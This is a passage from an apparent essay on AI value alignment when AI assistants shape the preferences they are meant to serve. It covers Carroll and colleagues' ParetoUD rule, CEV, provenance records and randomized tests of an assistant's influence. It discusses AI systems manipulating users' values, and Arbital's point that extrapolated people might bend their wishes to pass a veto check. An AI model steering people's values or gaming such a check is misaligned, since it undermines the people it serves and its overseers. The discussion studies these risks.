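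| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. They compare final reward to the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

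They list CEV under privileged reward, since it relies on one idealised judge. Their argument against such judges draws on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. By the standard of his original ambition, the AI should keep him writing, although he is now miserable and wants to stop. Choosing an excellent judge doesn't guarantee that the real person will be glad of the result. CEV partly avoids this problem, because Yudkowsky's version counts predictable regret as a reason not to act.

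Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. The AI may act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the actions that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for some version without making it worse for another. That leaves only doing nothing in Bob's case, but more options in Mara's. Telling her that her father's falls followed his new tablets would probably pass, since no Mara who could come about wants him to fall. Steering her towards the care home would fail, because a Mara who kept him at home and was glad of it would object. The rule is too cautious for general use, but it might suit an AI that doesn't yet know where Mara's will ends.

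Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a boy who hates piano lessons but will later love music. In that case, most people would want the AI to persist with the lessons. Because the boy and Bob have the same numbers, no formula that uses only those numbers can separate education from manipulation. Answering Christman's question, whether the person would disown the want on learning how it arose, requires the information that the numbers leave out.

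Carroll and colleagues' result is less decisive against CEV than the table might suggest. They show by example that each of eight rules can fail, but they don't prove that every possible rule must. Their model also covers only states of mind that the person could reach, whereas the ideal self in CEV may be one that nobody ever becomes. And in their model, Bob can dislike conspiracy theories but can't object to becoming someone who likes them. They suggest that adding attitudes toward such changes might make it clearer which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing without any theory of how to do it.

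Later work has mostly addressed legitimacy. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI learning people's moral preferences should follow some changes and ignore others, and that it can't tell which without understanding why the preferences changed. Someone's earlier answers may be the better guide if she has stopped weighing all the information in front of her, but the later ones are better if she has finally worked out what she thinks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population instead of one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment and with the ways people are connected.

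Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, depart furthest from the idea that an AI should avoid influencing people. They argue that tools, institutions and conversations always partly shape people's preferences, so alignment should be about governing how AI systems affect those preferences over time. In their view, this influence should leave people with coherent values that they endorse on reflection and that are well grounded in fact. It should also keep manipulation within bounds and leave people more capable when they are uncertain.

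This is a sensible description of good influence, and schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. But an AI with a target for how people's values should develop has a reason to influence those values, and Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove that reason. Whether such a target is an improvement depends on who sets it. A company that steered its users' values towards "coherence" would have to decide, for instance, whether Mara's loyalty to her town conflicts with her concern for children everywhere.

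### Recording where a view came from

An AI could also keep better records. In the toy model, it can work out Mara's original view if it has recorded its own first guess. Rearranging the formula gives h₀ = ((η + μ)x − μa₀)/η, which is (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0. But if the AI believes μ is 0.05 when it is really 0.1, it puts her original view at 0.1 instead of 0. Asking for her opinion before giving its own, and recording the answer, would be easier and more reliable.

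A provenance record for an assistant would show who first raised each reason in a conversation, how they put it and what happened to it afterwards. Suppose Mara now gives seven reasons for the care home, and the record shows that two came from her, one from her father's doctor and four from the assistant. It doesn't follow that four-sevenths of her leaning belongs to the assistant. One of her own two reasons, say her dread of finding him on the floor one morning, may matter more to her than the other six together. And if she has taken up the assistant's four reasons as her own, they are hers just as much as the bakery plan belongs to the woman whose friend worked it out.

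The record would also give Mara the history she needs to decide whether she still stands by her leaning. If someone has signed a paragraph containing reasons that a model made up, the AI could see from the record that the person had given only a rating. And if 40,000 people offer the same reason for the same policy, and the AI can use the record to trace that reason to one sentence in one model's answers, it can treat that as one source of the idea and look separately at how many of the 40,000 now have grounds of their own.

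A record of what an assistant mentioned would miss some of the assistant's influence, such as beliefs a person took from a newspaper it recommended two years ago. The record would also leave out considerations the assistant never raised. To find those, someone would have to compare the assistant's answers with a wider list, such as the points that other assistants, a social worker or a few friends would have raised.

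A separate program should label the assistant's contributions to the record, because if the assistant labelled its own, its mistakes about who said what would become part of the evidence. The record would also contain six weeks of Mara's doubts about her father, which a company might want to use and a court might demand to see. Someone who knew that might think less freely. Mara should probably hold the record herself and be able to delete it, even though an extrapolating AI would then have less evidence to work from.

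### Asking with and without the assistant

A record of the assistant's contributions doesn't show how much they changed a person's thinking. To estimate that, an AI could compare people's answers with and without the assistant. In the simplest version, Mara writes down what she thinks before the assistant replies and again at the end of the conversation. A few weeks later, she answers a third time without the assistant, to show whether any change has lasted.

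Before-and-after answers from one person are hard to interpret, because she might have changed her mind anyway. Comparing groups makes the AI's influence easier to measure. Suppose an AI gives its view to some people and withholds it from others, choosing at random, and that people's answers typically vary by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If hearing the AI's view moves people by 0.1 on average, about 140 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. This comparison would estimate μ directly, but it would reveal little about Mara herself, because the AI's influence on her might be much larger or smaller than the average.

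Asking people what they want also influences them, though. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing that people often construct a preference when asked for it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. After choosing between two options, they tend to like the chosen one more, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. So the test should work well on Mara's settled attachment to her town but badly on malaria and the hospice, where she has let the assistant do the ranking and the question itself might produce her unassisted answer.

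A difference between the answers also doesn't show that anything is wrong, since people answer differently after talking to a good teacher too. An AI can use the comparison to find where its influence is large, and it should look more closely at the history there. Where it finds no difference, it can be more confident that the answers reflect the person's will and not its own influence.

Withholding help also causes harm. If the people in the comparison group don't learn that a tablet may be causing their parents' falls, some of those parents will fall. An AI could avoid most of this harm by giving everyone the facts and withholding only its recommendation and its choice of which reason to put first. It couldn't then test the influence of the facts, but extrapolation would include the influence of true and relevant facts anyway.

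### Who draws the boundary first

These measures don't determine how much of an assistant's influence belongs to a person. CEV could leave that question to extrapolated people, as Yudkowsky would for animals. This is attractive because people might agree on the procedure while expecting different answers. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it. Someone who feels that her assistant is half her mind and someone who has never used one could agree to ask what they would think if they knew more.

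An AI that extrapolates what people want has to choose whether to include their assistants before it can ask the extrapolated people. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", as Yudkowsky put it, and here the choice of starting point affects the result. Suppose 70% of people extrapolated with their assistants would want assistants to count as part of a person's will, but only 40% of people extrapolated without them would. If a simple majority decides, each starting point confirms itself, and further reflection from either one would never lead to the other.

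Arbital describes a way to check one extrapolation against another, designed for a different worry, that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to building it, and lets them accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would trample on others if they had the power, and asks the contributors once more. If they reject that too, it shuts down. The AI must also remove any worry that the extrapolated people have about the check. Otherwise they would adjust their wishes in order to pass, and the check would change the result it was supposed to test.

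The same arrangement could work for assistants. The AI would extrapolate people together with their assistants, then let the same people, considered without them, approve or reject the result. A slant that the assistants had given everyone could then pass only if people without the assistants would accept it too. Because the people checking could block a result but not write one, they would have little power to impose their own narrower views. If they rejected it, the AI could leave assistants out and go no further than the points on which people with and without assistants agreed. The arrangement still favours one side by giving the veto to people without their assistants. That seems the right choice, because an unwanted influence is easier to add later than to remove, but a person like Otto might reasonably feel that a stranger had been given a veto over him.

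Showing the result to living people and asking whether they approve would be simpler, but Arbital warns against doing this casually, because the simulated future might contain things that could manipulate anyone who saw it, and viewers would be tempted to overrule whatever they disliked. It suggests a single volunteer who can answer only "proceed" or "stop". Even that volunteer would be judging a future that the AI had selected and presented.

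Another question is who belongs in the first group. CEV includes everyone alive, but small children and members of uncontacted tribes have had nearly opposite experiences of AI assistants. Members of uncontacted tribes are almost the only people assistants have not influenced, even indirectly, but they would have to learn what an assistant is before they could have a view on it, and the AI would be teaching them. A small child like Tomas knows what an assistant is, but has never had a view that one didn't help him form. Including both groups is fairer than excluding either, and it means that neither group's answer can serve as the neutral one.

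The people who build the AI influence it first, because they write the definition of a person that it starts from. They will probably have used AI assistants to write the code, and may well have asked one whether thinking handed to an AI is part of a person's own volition. If so, an answer that one company's model gave to a few dozen engineers could determine how the AI interprets everyone's will.

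They could reduce that risk by deciding in public, before the AI runs, and by asking a wide range of ordinary people for their views before those people consult their assistants. Companies that sell assistants have an interest in the outcome, so they should probably not run the consultation. People would still disagree, and many would be answering a question they had never thought about. But the AI could not have influenced their answers, which would predate it, although the assistants they already use might have.
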